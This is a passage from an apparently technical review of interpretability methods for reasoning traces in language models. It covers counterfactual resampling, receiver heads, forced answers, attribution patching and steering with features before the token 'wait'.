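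For each sentence $S_i$, the model writes 100 continuations from just after the sentence and 100 from just before it. In the second set it has to write a new sentence, $T_i$, in the old one's place. Often the new sentence means much the same as the old one, and then the comparison reveals little. The researchers therefore turn both sentences into vectors with a small language model and keep only the continuations in which the two have a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in their data. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

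$$I(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays in the trace, and $A'$ is the final answer when a different sentence replaces it. The KL divergence is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution, and it grows as their distributions differ more.

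Here is an invented example for a problem where the model ends up with either 19 or 20:

| | Rollouts | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New sentence, different meaning | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| New sentence, similar meaning | 60 | 48 | 12 |

Only the first two rows count. The share of 19s is 80% with the sentence and 25% without it, so the importance is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.20), or about 0.70. Without the filter, the share of 19s in the replaced set would be 58%, and the importance would be only 0.13.

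The two answers come from one of the study's problems, which is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first gets 20, because each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary once its leading zero is dropped. Expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 of the trace. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the binary digits from there. Expected accuracy jumps at this sentence, which has the highest importance in the trace.

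Across all the traces, sentences that make a plan or express doubt had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculate or recall facts. The same was true of a smaller model based on Llama. Calculations make up about a third of all sentences, but the model tends to write the same calculation again when it has to replace one.

The answer can still depend on the calculations. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to multiply numbers by writing out every intermediate result, then replaced one of those results with a random number. In one case they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model wrote that 8493 × 7 is 59471 instead of 59451. The error often reached the final answer, though the model tended to ignore the change when one factor was 0 or 1 and it could copy the other. Removing all the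 words from the training traces, leaving only numbers and symbols, did not hurt its performance.

The two results are compatible. Resampling tests only sentences the model is likely to write at that point, whereas Zhu and colleagues inserted numbers their model would almost never write. A calculation can have low counterfactual importance because the model would do the same sum anyway, even though everything after it depends on the result. Zhu and colleagues' model was also small and trained for two narrow tasks, so its words may have served fewer functions than those of a general reasoning model.

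Counterfactual importance has three other weaknesses. The estimate is noisy if fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. The score also has no sign, so a sentence that leads the model to the right answer can score the same as one that leads it to a wrong answer. Finally, the score measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through the later text it causes the model to write.

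To trace some of those later effects, Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much a sentence changes the probability of a particular later sentence. This score does have a sign, which shows whether the later sentence becomes more or less likely. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a later decision to go through every step again 32 percentage points more likely. An earlier sentence that added up all the 4s made rechecking them later 22 points less likely.

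### Following the attention

Resampling a trace of average length takes about 14,400 continuations. Attention weights are much cheaper, since the model computes them anyway. Bogdan and colleagues average a head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences to get $\bar a_{ij}$, the attention from sentence *i* to sentence *j*. They then average over the $n_j$ sentences that come at least four sentences later:

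$$r_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \ge j+4} \bar a_{ij}$$

For most heads, $r_j$ is fairly even across the trace, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, have sharp peaks at a few sentences. The researchers identify receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread. The same heads tended to qualify in both halves of the problems, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 strongest also tended to peak at the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads reached 0.45.

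Receiver-head attention peaks mostly on sentences that express planning, doubt or checking, which partly matches the resampling results. The match is weak for individual sentences, with a correlation of 0.22 between the receiver-head attention a sentence gets and its effect on later sentences.

Ablating receiver heads gives modest evidence that they matter. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of problems. It solved 27.7% after the researchers ablated the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads, and 37.3% after they instead ablated other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads ablated, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart.

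A sentence's score also depends on its position in the trace, as the researchers acknowledge. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the tokens after a late sentence divide their attention among more text, which lowers that sentence's score. Tokens also attend more to nearby text, which raises the score of a late sentence because all the tokens that can attend to it are nearby. These biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel. The researchers found no sign that they invalidate the results and corrected for them only by leaving out the closest sentences.

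High attention to a sentence also doesn't prove that the model uses it. The third measure in *Thought Anchors* tests this by blocking all attention to sentence *i*, in every layer and head, while the text stays the same. If $p_t$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens at position *t*, and $p_t^{(-i)}$ the distribution with sentence *i* hidden, the effect on sentence *j* is

$$D(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_t \,\big\|\, p_t^{(-i)}\big]$$

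where $T_j$ is the set of positions in sentence *j*. Bogdan and colleagues average the logarithm of each divergence, but the idea is the same. In the hexadecimal problem, hiding sentence 12, where the model first doubts its answer of 20, had a strong effect on sentence 43, where it notes that the new method gives 19. It also affected sentence 66, where the model realises that leading zeros don't count.

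Because the text is fixed, this measure captures direct dependence and leaves out effects that pass through rewritten sentences. It correlates only weakly with the resampling scores, at 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. The model also receives a text with a gap in it, which is unlike anything in its training, so the gap itself may cause some of the change.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied the same method to long addition, which is convenient because the researcher knows every intermediate value. The study compares an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, at three stages of training: after it learned from example answers, after it learned from preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

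Most of the dependence was local. In the final version of the model, hiding a step changed the predictions in the next step by an average divergence of 1.42, and those eleven or more steps later by 0.02. The direct effect on the answer was largest in the last fifth of the trace, at 0.49, compared with at most 0.11 before that. On average, though, hiding a step did not make the answer the model had written less likely, and if anything made it slightly more likely. A large divergence therefore shows that the predictions changed, but not that the hidden step supported the answer.

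### When several sentences fix the same answer

Scoring one sentence at a time can miss sentences that matter together. In the hexadecimal trace, the model works out the decimal value 419,430 in sentences 20 to 33 and again in sentences 46 to 60. By the end, either calculation would probably be enough for the right answer, so each would look unimportant if a researcher hid it alone. This is called overdetermination, and Bogdan and colleagues list it among the problems their methods do not fully handle.

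They also use the word for a slightly different situation, in which the text so far largely determines what the model writes next. For example, most replacements for a calculation mean the same as the original. The semantic filter helps by keeping only the replacements that differ in meaning. It doesn't help when there is a second copy elsewhere in the text, or when the model skips a step and does it three sentences later.

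Dalton tested for copies directly. In written addition, a model typically states a carry in one step ("write down 2, carry 1") and uses it in the next ("2 + 4 + 1"). Dalton had the final model continue a partly written trace with some of the earlier text hidden. Hiding only the step that used a carry changed the digit in that column no more often than hiding a random step. Hiding both the step that stated the carry and the step that used it changed the digit more often than hiding a random pair of steps, but the difference was clear only in this final version.

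The final model gave the correct sum in 92.9% of cases with everything visible, 78.6% with a random pair of steps hidden and 53.6% with the two carry steps hidden. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a small sample. Hiding the carry steps also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop. Still, testing only one step at a time would have made the carry seem no more important than any other text.

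Testing every pair of sentences takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and 100 rollouts for each would mean more than a million continuations. It helps to know in advance which sentences might duplicate each other, as we do for addition problems. For an open-ended proof, somebody would have to work that out first.

### Peaks in information and uncertainty

Some researchers look for special positions without removing anything. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, measured how closely the last-layer activation at each token is related to an activation for the correct answer, which they obtained by running the reference answer through the model. Mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, is very hard to compute for vectors with thousands of numbers. They used a substitute called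 the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

$K_X$ contains the similarity of every two activations among *n* items, $K_Y$ the similarity of the corresponding answers, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is high when items with similar activations also have similar answers. A position counts as a peak if its value $m_t$ is far above the rest of the trace:

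$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values that a quarter and three quarters of the positions fall below.

In six reasoning models, between 0.5% and 5% of positions were peaks. Converting the activations at those positions into words with the model's output layer most often produced words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Let" and "Okay", along with ordinary words like "The". Models without reasoning training had weaker peaks.

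To test whether such words matter, they stopped the models from writing some of them and measured accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell considerably, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference. The decline wasn't steady, and accuracy sometimes rose as they banned more words. They noticed that a model that couldn't write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead, another case of a model substituting one route for another.

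This shows that the models depend on some of these words, but it is weaker evidence that the peaks matter. "So" and "Let" are very common in mathematical writing, and banning a random token has little effect if the model rarely uses it. Banning equally common words would be a fairer control. The ban also applies to the whole trace, so it can't separate the effect of a "So" at a peak from the effect of a "So" elsewhere.

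The paper offers a theoretical link as well. If *y* is the correct answer, $H(y)$ its entropy and $h_j$ the activation at step *j*, the best achievable error rate $p_e$ satisfies

$$p_e \le \frac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j=1}^{T} I(y; h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

The more information the activations contain about the answer in total, the lower this limit is. But each term in the sum counts only the information a step adds to that from earlier steps, while the measured peaks count all the information about the answer present at that step. A peak that only repeats earlier information would not change the limit.

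Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities, which needs no access to activations. They computed five quantities for each token, such as the entropy of the distribution and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They took the mean and maximum of each over the first *T* tokens of a trace, for six values of *T* from 128 to 2,048, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. If the classifier did better with the first *T* tokens than with the full trace, they called the best *T* the commitment point:

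$$\Delta(T) = \text{PR-AUC}(T) - \text{PR-AUC}(\text{full})$$

PR-AUC measures how well a classifier finds failures without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The study classes 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset as committed failures, where an early stretch of the trace predicted failure best. It classes the other nine as persistent uncertainty, where the full trace predicted failure about as well or better.

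The average advantage of the early stretch was only 0.013. Δ was positive in all 14 committed cases by definition, because a case counts as committed only if its Δ is positive, so this result isn't the statistical confirmation the paper presents it as. Choosing the best of several lengths also pushes Δ up. Even a real advantage needn't mean that the model's answer was already fixed, because averaging over a longer text dilutes an early signal.

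The main limitation of the commitment point for locating a step is that it describes a whole dataset rather than a single trace. A value of 512 means that the first 512 tokens predicted failure best across many traces, not that anything happened at token 512 of a particular trace.

### Stopping the model and asking

The most direct way to find out when a model has its answer is to interrupt it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut a trace after each sentence, add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and record what the model fills in. This gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer before any reasoning. The last change comes right after sentence

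$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \ne A_{i+1}\,\}$$

Forced answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back, so the researchers also compute a smoothed series that switches to a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, the paper reports that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The researchers also trained a probe to detect when the current answer would match the final one. Stopping at that point saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

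The average of 32% combines very different tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Never changed, raw | Never changed, smoothed | Changes per trace, raw | Changes per trace, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

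"Decide early" is a fair description of how the model chooses tools, but a poor one of how it does mathematics. Choosing a tool hardly requires reasoning, and the answer almost never changes. In mathematics, the answer changed in about four out of five traces. In those traces, an average of 43% of the reasoning came after the last change, or 52% after smoothing.

Dalton used the same technique on addition and found that answers become stable late. The models could do most of these sums without written reasoning. On 100 problems with two or four digits, two of the versions got 99% and 98% right when they answered immediately. When they had to answer after two thirds of a written solution, accuracy was only 17% to 22%, but with the complete solution it was 89% to 96%.

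On longer sums, with four or six digits, the study counted an answer as committed from the first cut after which every forced answer was correct. At most 18.8% of the cases in any group had reached that point halfway through the trace, and at most 44.4% had reached it 80% of the way through.

In a made-up trace for 47 + 36, the step at which the model reaches its answer depends on the counting rule. Say the forced answers after zero to nine steps are 83, 3, 3, 13, 83, 13, 13, 83, 83, 83. The model sometimes gives a partial result because it is still adding the units. If the rule uses the first correct answer, the model had its answer before the first step. If the rule uses the last change, the model reached its answer after the seventh step. If a new answer has to appear three times in a row to be accepted, neither 3 nor 13 qualifies, and the trace counts as one in which the answer never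 changed.

An answer that a researcher can elicit is not always one the model has settled on, so a model can seem finished at the prompt when judged by its first correct answer and still undecided near the end when judged by its last change. This does not fully explain why the two papers disagree, since Datta and colleagues also count the last change. They use different models and mostly different tasks from Dalton, and their smoothing removes short-lived changes. They also compare each answer with the model's own final answer, whereas Dalton requires the correct one, so a trace that settles on a wrong sum never counts as committed under Dalton's measure. The sums may also be a special case, because a model that has just written down a column total may give that number instead of the full sum.

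Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid some of these problems by calculating the probability of each possible answer exactly instead of having the model write one. For a yes-or-no question, they compute

$$\delta_t = \log p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } t) - \log p(\text{no} \mid \text{text up to } t)$$

where each term adds up several ways of phrasing the answer. The model counts as committed at the first position where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, equivalent to 88% confidence, and never switches sides before the answer appears. In short tasks, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was committed 17 to 31 tokens before it wrote its verdict, on average, out of about 37 to 54. The measure follows the model's own answer even when that answer is wrong.

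They also warn that continuing a model's text from different points can't show when it committed to an answer if the model always writes its most likely token. Any such model reproduces the rest of its own text exactly from any starting point, so the final answer is always the same, regardless of when the model committed to it.

Comparing the forced answers before and after a sentence also gives a score for that sentence. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations scored highest, not plans. The method also missed the decisive sentence 13 in the hexadecimal problem. Deciding to convert the number to decimal doesn't help a model that has to answer before it can do the conversion, which takes another 28 sentences.

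### From a sentence to what happened inside it

All these scores measure how much a position in the text matters, but they don't identify what at that position made the difference. Sentence 13 might matter because it mentions decimal numbers, because it proposes a second method, or because "Alternatively" makes the model less likely to keep its first answer. Of the five replacement sentences that the paper lists, the two that led to the right answer proposed to convert the number to decimal or to convert it "step by step". Two of the other three started converting individual digits to binary, and the third only proposed to think about the conversion. This suggests that the proposal to convert the whole number made the difference, but five examples are too few to settle it, and they describe only the text, not the computation behind it.

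The activations contain information about a sentence's role. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations, and it sorted sentences into their eight categories fairly well, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.71. But this shows only that the role can be decoded, and a high importance score for a sentence still applies to thousands of feature-position pairs at once.

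Knowing the content of a step doesn't show which positions matter either. Dalton knew which carry each step needed, and a probe could read an incoming carry from the activations at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than pushing them in random directions. Another experiment replaced the activations at the eight tokens before a column calculation with those from a matching problem with the opposite carry. Using the new carry would have changed one digit of the sum, but the model didn't give the changed sum in any of the 64 pairs of problems.

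## Measuring one feature at one position: the features before "wait"

The smallest experiment that joins the two levels measures how one feature at one position affects the next token. It needs no rollouts, because a single run gives the next token's probabilities. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, measured this at the position just before a reasoning model writes "wait". The word often appears where a model goes back to check its work or changes its approach, and Qian and colleagues found it among the words at their information peaks.

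### The exact effect and its estimate

Troitskii and colleagues cut each trace right before "wait" and call the remaining text *x*. Their output is the total probability that the next token is "wait" in any of its spellings:

$$M(x) = \sum_{y \in Y_{\mathrm{wait}}} p(y \mid x)$$

For feature *j*, the ablation effect at the last token of *x* is

$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j \leftarrow 0)$$

The feature was promoting "wait" if $m_j$ is positive and suppressing it if $m_j$ is negative. With 32,768 features in the dictionary, measuring every effect exactly could take 32,769 runs per text, so the researchers used attribution instead.

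The attribution formula follows in one step. Let $a$ be the residual-stream vector at the last token and $d_j$ the feature's direction. Setting the activation to zero turns $a$ into $a - f_j d_j$. If *M* changed in a straight line between these two points, its new value would be $M(a) - f_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla_a M$. Subtracting that from $M(a)$ leaves

$$\hat m_j(x) = f_j\,(d_j \cdot \nabla_a M)$$

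For example, suppose that the vector has only two numbers, the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), its activation is 2, and the gradient is (0.125, 0.0625). The estimate is 2 × (0.6 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.0625) = 0.25. If "wait" has a probability of 50% and the feature adds 1 to its log odds, removing the feature lowers the probability to 27%. The exact effect is therefore 0.23, close to the estimate. In another text, the feature also adds 1 to the log odds, but the probability of "wait" is 98.2%. Removing the feature lowers it to 95.3%, an effect of 0.029. The estimate is only 0.018, about 40% too low, because the curve of probability against log odds is flatter at 98.2% than at 95.3%.

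Such estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with exact ablations in the 2024 case studies by Templeton and colleagues, but *AtP* reported many components that the estimate ranked far too low, especially where attention weights were close to 0 or 1 and barely responded to small changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a formula for the leading part of the error. For a feature set to zero, it is

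$$m_j - \hat m_j \approx -\tfrac{1}{2} f_j^2\; d_j^{\top} H\, d_j$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of *M*, which describe how the gradient itself changes. In the 98.2% example this term is about 0.009, and adding it raises the estimate from 0.018 to 0.026. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. They also found that most of the curvature comes from the later layers and not from the component itself, so a researcher cannot predict the error by looking at the component alone.

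Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in one test, and that many errors on a single prompt had the same sign. They therefore measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure exactly the components with the largest estimates.

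Both papers mainly tested attention heads and neurons, so the size of the errors may differ for dictionary features. Troitskii and colleagues do not report exact ablations of the features they selected, although checking 100 features would take only 100 extra runs per text.

### A dictionary shared by two models

Troitskii and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues also used. Their features come from a crosscoder trained on layer 15 of this model and of its base model, which has had no reasoning training. Both models process the same text. The crosscoder combines their two vectors at each position into one list of activations, then rebuilds each vector with a separate set of directions:

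$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^B \cdot a^B + w_j^R \cdot a^R + b_j)$$

$$a^B \approx b^B + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B, \qquad a^R \approx b^R + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^R$$

*B* stands for the base model and *R* for the reasoning model. Feature *j* always has the same activation in both, but its direction may be long in one and close to zero in the other. Researchers use the lengths to judge which model has the feature:

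$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^R\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^R\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

A value near 0 suggests that only the base model has the feature, a value near 1 that only the reasoning model has it, and a value near 0.5 that both do.

This classification can go wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its two directions. Suppose a concept exists in both models with activation *f* and directions of length 1. One shared feature adds 2*f* to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add *f* each, so the total is the same and the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. The penalty can also shrink a model's direction to zero if the concept is present but weaker in that model.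 Minder and colleagues found both errors in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and recommend a different sparsity rule that largely avoids them.

Troitskii and colleagues used the penalty that causes these errors, and they advise readers to treat their classification with caution. None of the 50 features that most promoted "wait" belonged to the base model alone. The 50 that most suppressed it included more reasoning-only features than the 50 that most promoted it. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning training creates features that suppress "wait" as well as features that promote it.

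### Fifty features for "wait" and fifty against

The traces came from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) and covered ten kinds of problem. Of 500 traces, 193 contained "wait". Troitskii and colleagues averaged each feature's estimated effect over the cut texts, ranked the features by that average, and kept the highest and lowest. Their paper gives the number of cut texts as 350 in one passage and 620 in another.

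Averaging over every "wait" can hide differences between them. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the probability of the answer jumps, as in "Wait, but actually", from one that comes after it, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". If a feature matters for only one kind, averaging over both dilutes its score.

The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But", in passages where the model backtracks or checks itself. The suppressing features were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of the reasoning, and another on final answers in mathematical texts.

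The researchers then steered with all 100 features on a single problem, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. They used ten strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and generated up to 200 tokens each time. A strength of 1.5 means that the added vector is one and a half times as long as the activation it is added to, so this is a drastic intervention. Steering with many of the promoting features soon produced nothing but "wait wait wait". Four features gave more interesting results, and three of them were from the suppressing list:

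- One made the model return to its initial approach.
- Another made it express uncertainty, mostly by repeating "I don't know".
- A third brought up unrelated knowledge, such as a supposed new study about the US government.
- The fourth made the model conclude when added and try again when subtracted.

As a check, the researchers counted the characters before the next "wait". Adding a suppressing feature delayed the word, as predicted. Adding a promoting feature should have brought it forward, but on average the word came slightly later. The researchers attribute this to steering too strongly. That is plausible given the degenerate text, but the experiment still confirmed only half of the prediction.

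They also tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems where the model's normal answers contained "wait". They steered at strength 1.5 for only the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout made the text worse. A language model rated how well the text matched the intended behaviour on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Steered feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length | Match with intended behaviour |
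|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% | – | – |
| 188 | Suppresses | 84% | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81% | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61% | +45% | 36 |

With 100 problems, differences of two or three points are well within chance. The drop to 61% is too large to attribute to chance, but any vector this large could damage the reasoning, so a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison. All four features made the answers longer, including the three that suppress "wait", so the extra length did not depend on the model writing "wait" more often.

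### Steering tests the feature, not its location

The attribution scores describe one position, the last token before "wait", but the steering covers many. In the primes experiment, the researchers added the direction at that token and every token generated afterwards. On MATH-500 they added it during the first 100 tokens, where, according to Venhoff and colleagues, reasoning models typically rephrase the task. These experiments show that the direction can change how the model reasons, but not that the feature's activity just before "wait" normally does so. The steering results would look the same whether the direction works only at that token, equally well at any token, or only when it is present at many tokens in a row. Distinguishing these possibilities requires adding the direction at one position at a time.

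The scores also leave out the earlier positions, where the decision to backtrack may begin. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same model without a dictionary. They subtracted the average activation over all their traces from the average near backtracking and steered with the difference. This vector worked best when they took the activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. At layer 10, a vector computed from the base model's activations worked about as well on the reasoning model as one computed from the reasoning model's own activations, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

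Ward and colleagues' base-derived vector does not directly raise the score of "wait", whereas Troitskii and colleagues found that their promoting features mostly give "Wait" when decoded into words. This difference makes sense because ranking features by their effect on one word, at the last position before it, favours features closely tied to producing that word, and the model's reasons for producing it may lie further back. Ward and colleagues also steered throughout generation, so their result shows where to find a useful direction but not where the model uses it. They found that the model sometimes backtracked without the direction being present, and that the direction was sometimes present with no backtracking afterwards. They suspect that it is one of several triggers.

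The choice of layer also matters. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied the output layers of two other reasoning models to their intermediate vectors just before "Wait". In the 28-layer model, words such as "but" and "so" became prominent around layer 18, and "Wait" entered the top 20 only at layer 21. The corresponding layers in the 36-layer model were 23 and 26. Even at a single position, a dictionary for one layer therefore captures one stage of a process that spans all the layers.

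### When either of two pairs is enough

Overdetermination can hide feature-position pairs as well as sentences. Suppose that a feature for doubt is active on the last word of a sentence and again on the full stop, and that either is enough to make the model write "wait":

| Doubt feature set to zero | Probability of "wait" | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | – |
| On the last word | 90% | 0 |
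| On the full stop | 90% | 0 |
| At both positions | 10% | 0.8 |

The gradient estimate for each pair would also be close to zero, because weakening one activation slightly changes nothing while the other is intact. If the model instead needed both pairs, each single ablation would have an effect of 0.8, and the two effects would sum to 1.6, twice the true joint effect.

One way to detect the redundancy is to start from the bottom row and restore one pair at a time, since restoring either would bring the probability back to 90%. Another is to ablate pairs together, but with 300 active features at each of ten positions, there are already about 4.5 million ways to choose two pairs.

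Real models do spread information in this way, though the evidence needs careful reading. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features for people's names in GPT-2, at the last position of prompts that the model has to complete with the right name. Removing the feature for one name lowered that name's lead over the wrong name by 0.67 logits on prompts where it was the correct answer. Removing fifteen features together lowered the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. The average may have fallen so little partly because each feature affects only prompts with its own name, so most of the fifteen are irrelevant to many of the prompts. But even the loss of 0.67 is small compared with a lead of 3.71, which suggests that other components carry most of the information.

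*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a clearer case in a model with a specially designed MLP. Ablating a single unit that distinguishes function words from content words had almost no effect on the next token, which the paper attributes to many other units carrying the same distinction. It recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once.

Joint ablation can work well at a single position if researchers have a good shortlist of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected sets of features for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt, then removed each set at the prompt's final position. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. As a control, the researchers removed random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and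 as strongly. The same test would suit the 50 features that promote "wait".

### Checking an answer at a fixed place

Positions are easier to compare when every trace has the same layout. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The trained model always lists its attempts and marks each one with either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. The position just before "this" or "not" therefore has the same role in every trace, and a probe there could tell correct from incorrect attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers.

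The researchers then looked for the components behind this. In each MLP layer of the model's second half, they first switched off the 50 output vectors that best matched the probe's direction for a correct answer. The probability of "this" fell, but it was still the most likely word. Switching off vectors for incorrect answers as well had a larger effect, because an inactive neuron in this model has a slightly negative value instead of zero. It therefore pushes a little against "incorrect", and setting it to zero removes that push.

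Attention heads mattered more. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the 576 heads placed at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had found a solution. Switching off three of them made the model reject correct solutions almost every time and keep searching. The researchers did this only when the model was about to mark an attempt, so their intervention was tied to a position, unlike the "wait" steering. Switching off the same heads at other positions would show whether the check depends on them only at that point.

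The result was weaker in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, where the researchers had to switch off 351 heads. That model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait", repeated the sum and accepted it. The failed check at one position didn't determine the outcome, because the model could check again a few tokens later.

### Confidence and backtracking

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) compares steering at one token with steering over a longer stretch. It examines three 32-billion-parameter models at answer proposals, which are sentences where a model states an answer and could stop. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed it about five to nine times on average.

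The researchers extracted two directions from the residual stream. For the confidence direction, they added a sentence after each proposal that asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They then added or subtracted each direction at a single token. The table shows the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each direction.

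| Model | Direction | Gap in probability of a backtracking word | Gap in confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Distill 32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| Distill 32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment direction has little influence on confidence. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. The commitment direction mostly corresponds to words like "But" and "However", which may be why it affects the next word but has little effect on the confidence rating.

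Changing the next word is different from ending the reasoning. When the researchers added a confident sentence after a proposal instead of steering, the probability of a backtracking word fell much less than with single-token steering at full strength, but all three models were more likely to finish their reasoning within 128 tokens.

Adding the confidence direction at every token after an earlier proposal shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four proposals, while subtracting it lengthened the trace by 2,511 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. Weak steering from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Delaying the steering by 5,000 tokens eliminated most of the accuracy loss, but also about half or more of the reduction in length. This fits the idea that doubt is more useful early in a trace,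 although the delay also means less steering overall.

Cheng and colleagues point out that none of this proves that the models use the direction to the same extent on their own. In Olmo and Qwen, the direction's natural strength at a proposal correlated with whether the model stopped there (0.49 and 0.64, respectively). In Distill 32B the correlation was zero, even though steering that model with the direction worked very well.

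## Graphs whose nodes are features at positions

An effect score for a feature just before "wait" doesn't show what activated that feature. The cause could be another feature at the same position or one twenty tokens earlier. Researchers trace such chains of causes with attribution graphs. Most nodes in these graphs are features at specific positions, and each edge estimates how much one node contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic.

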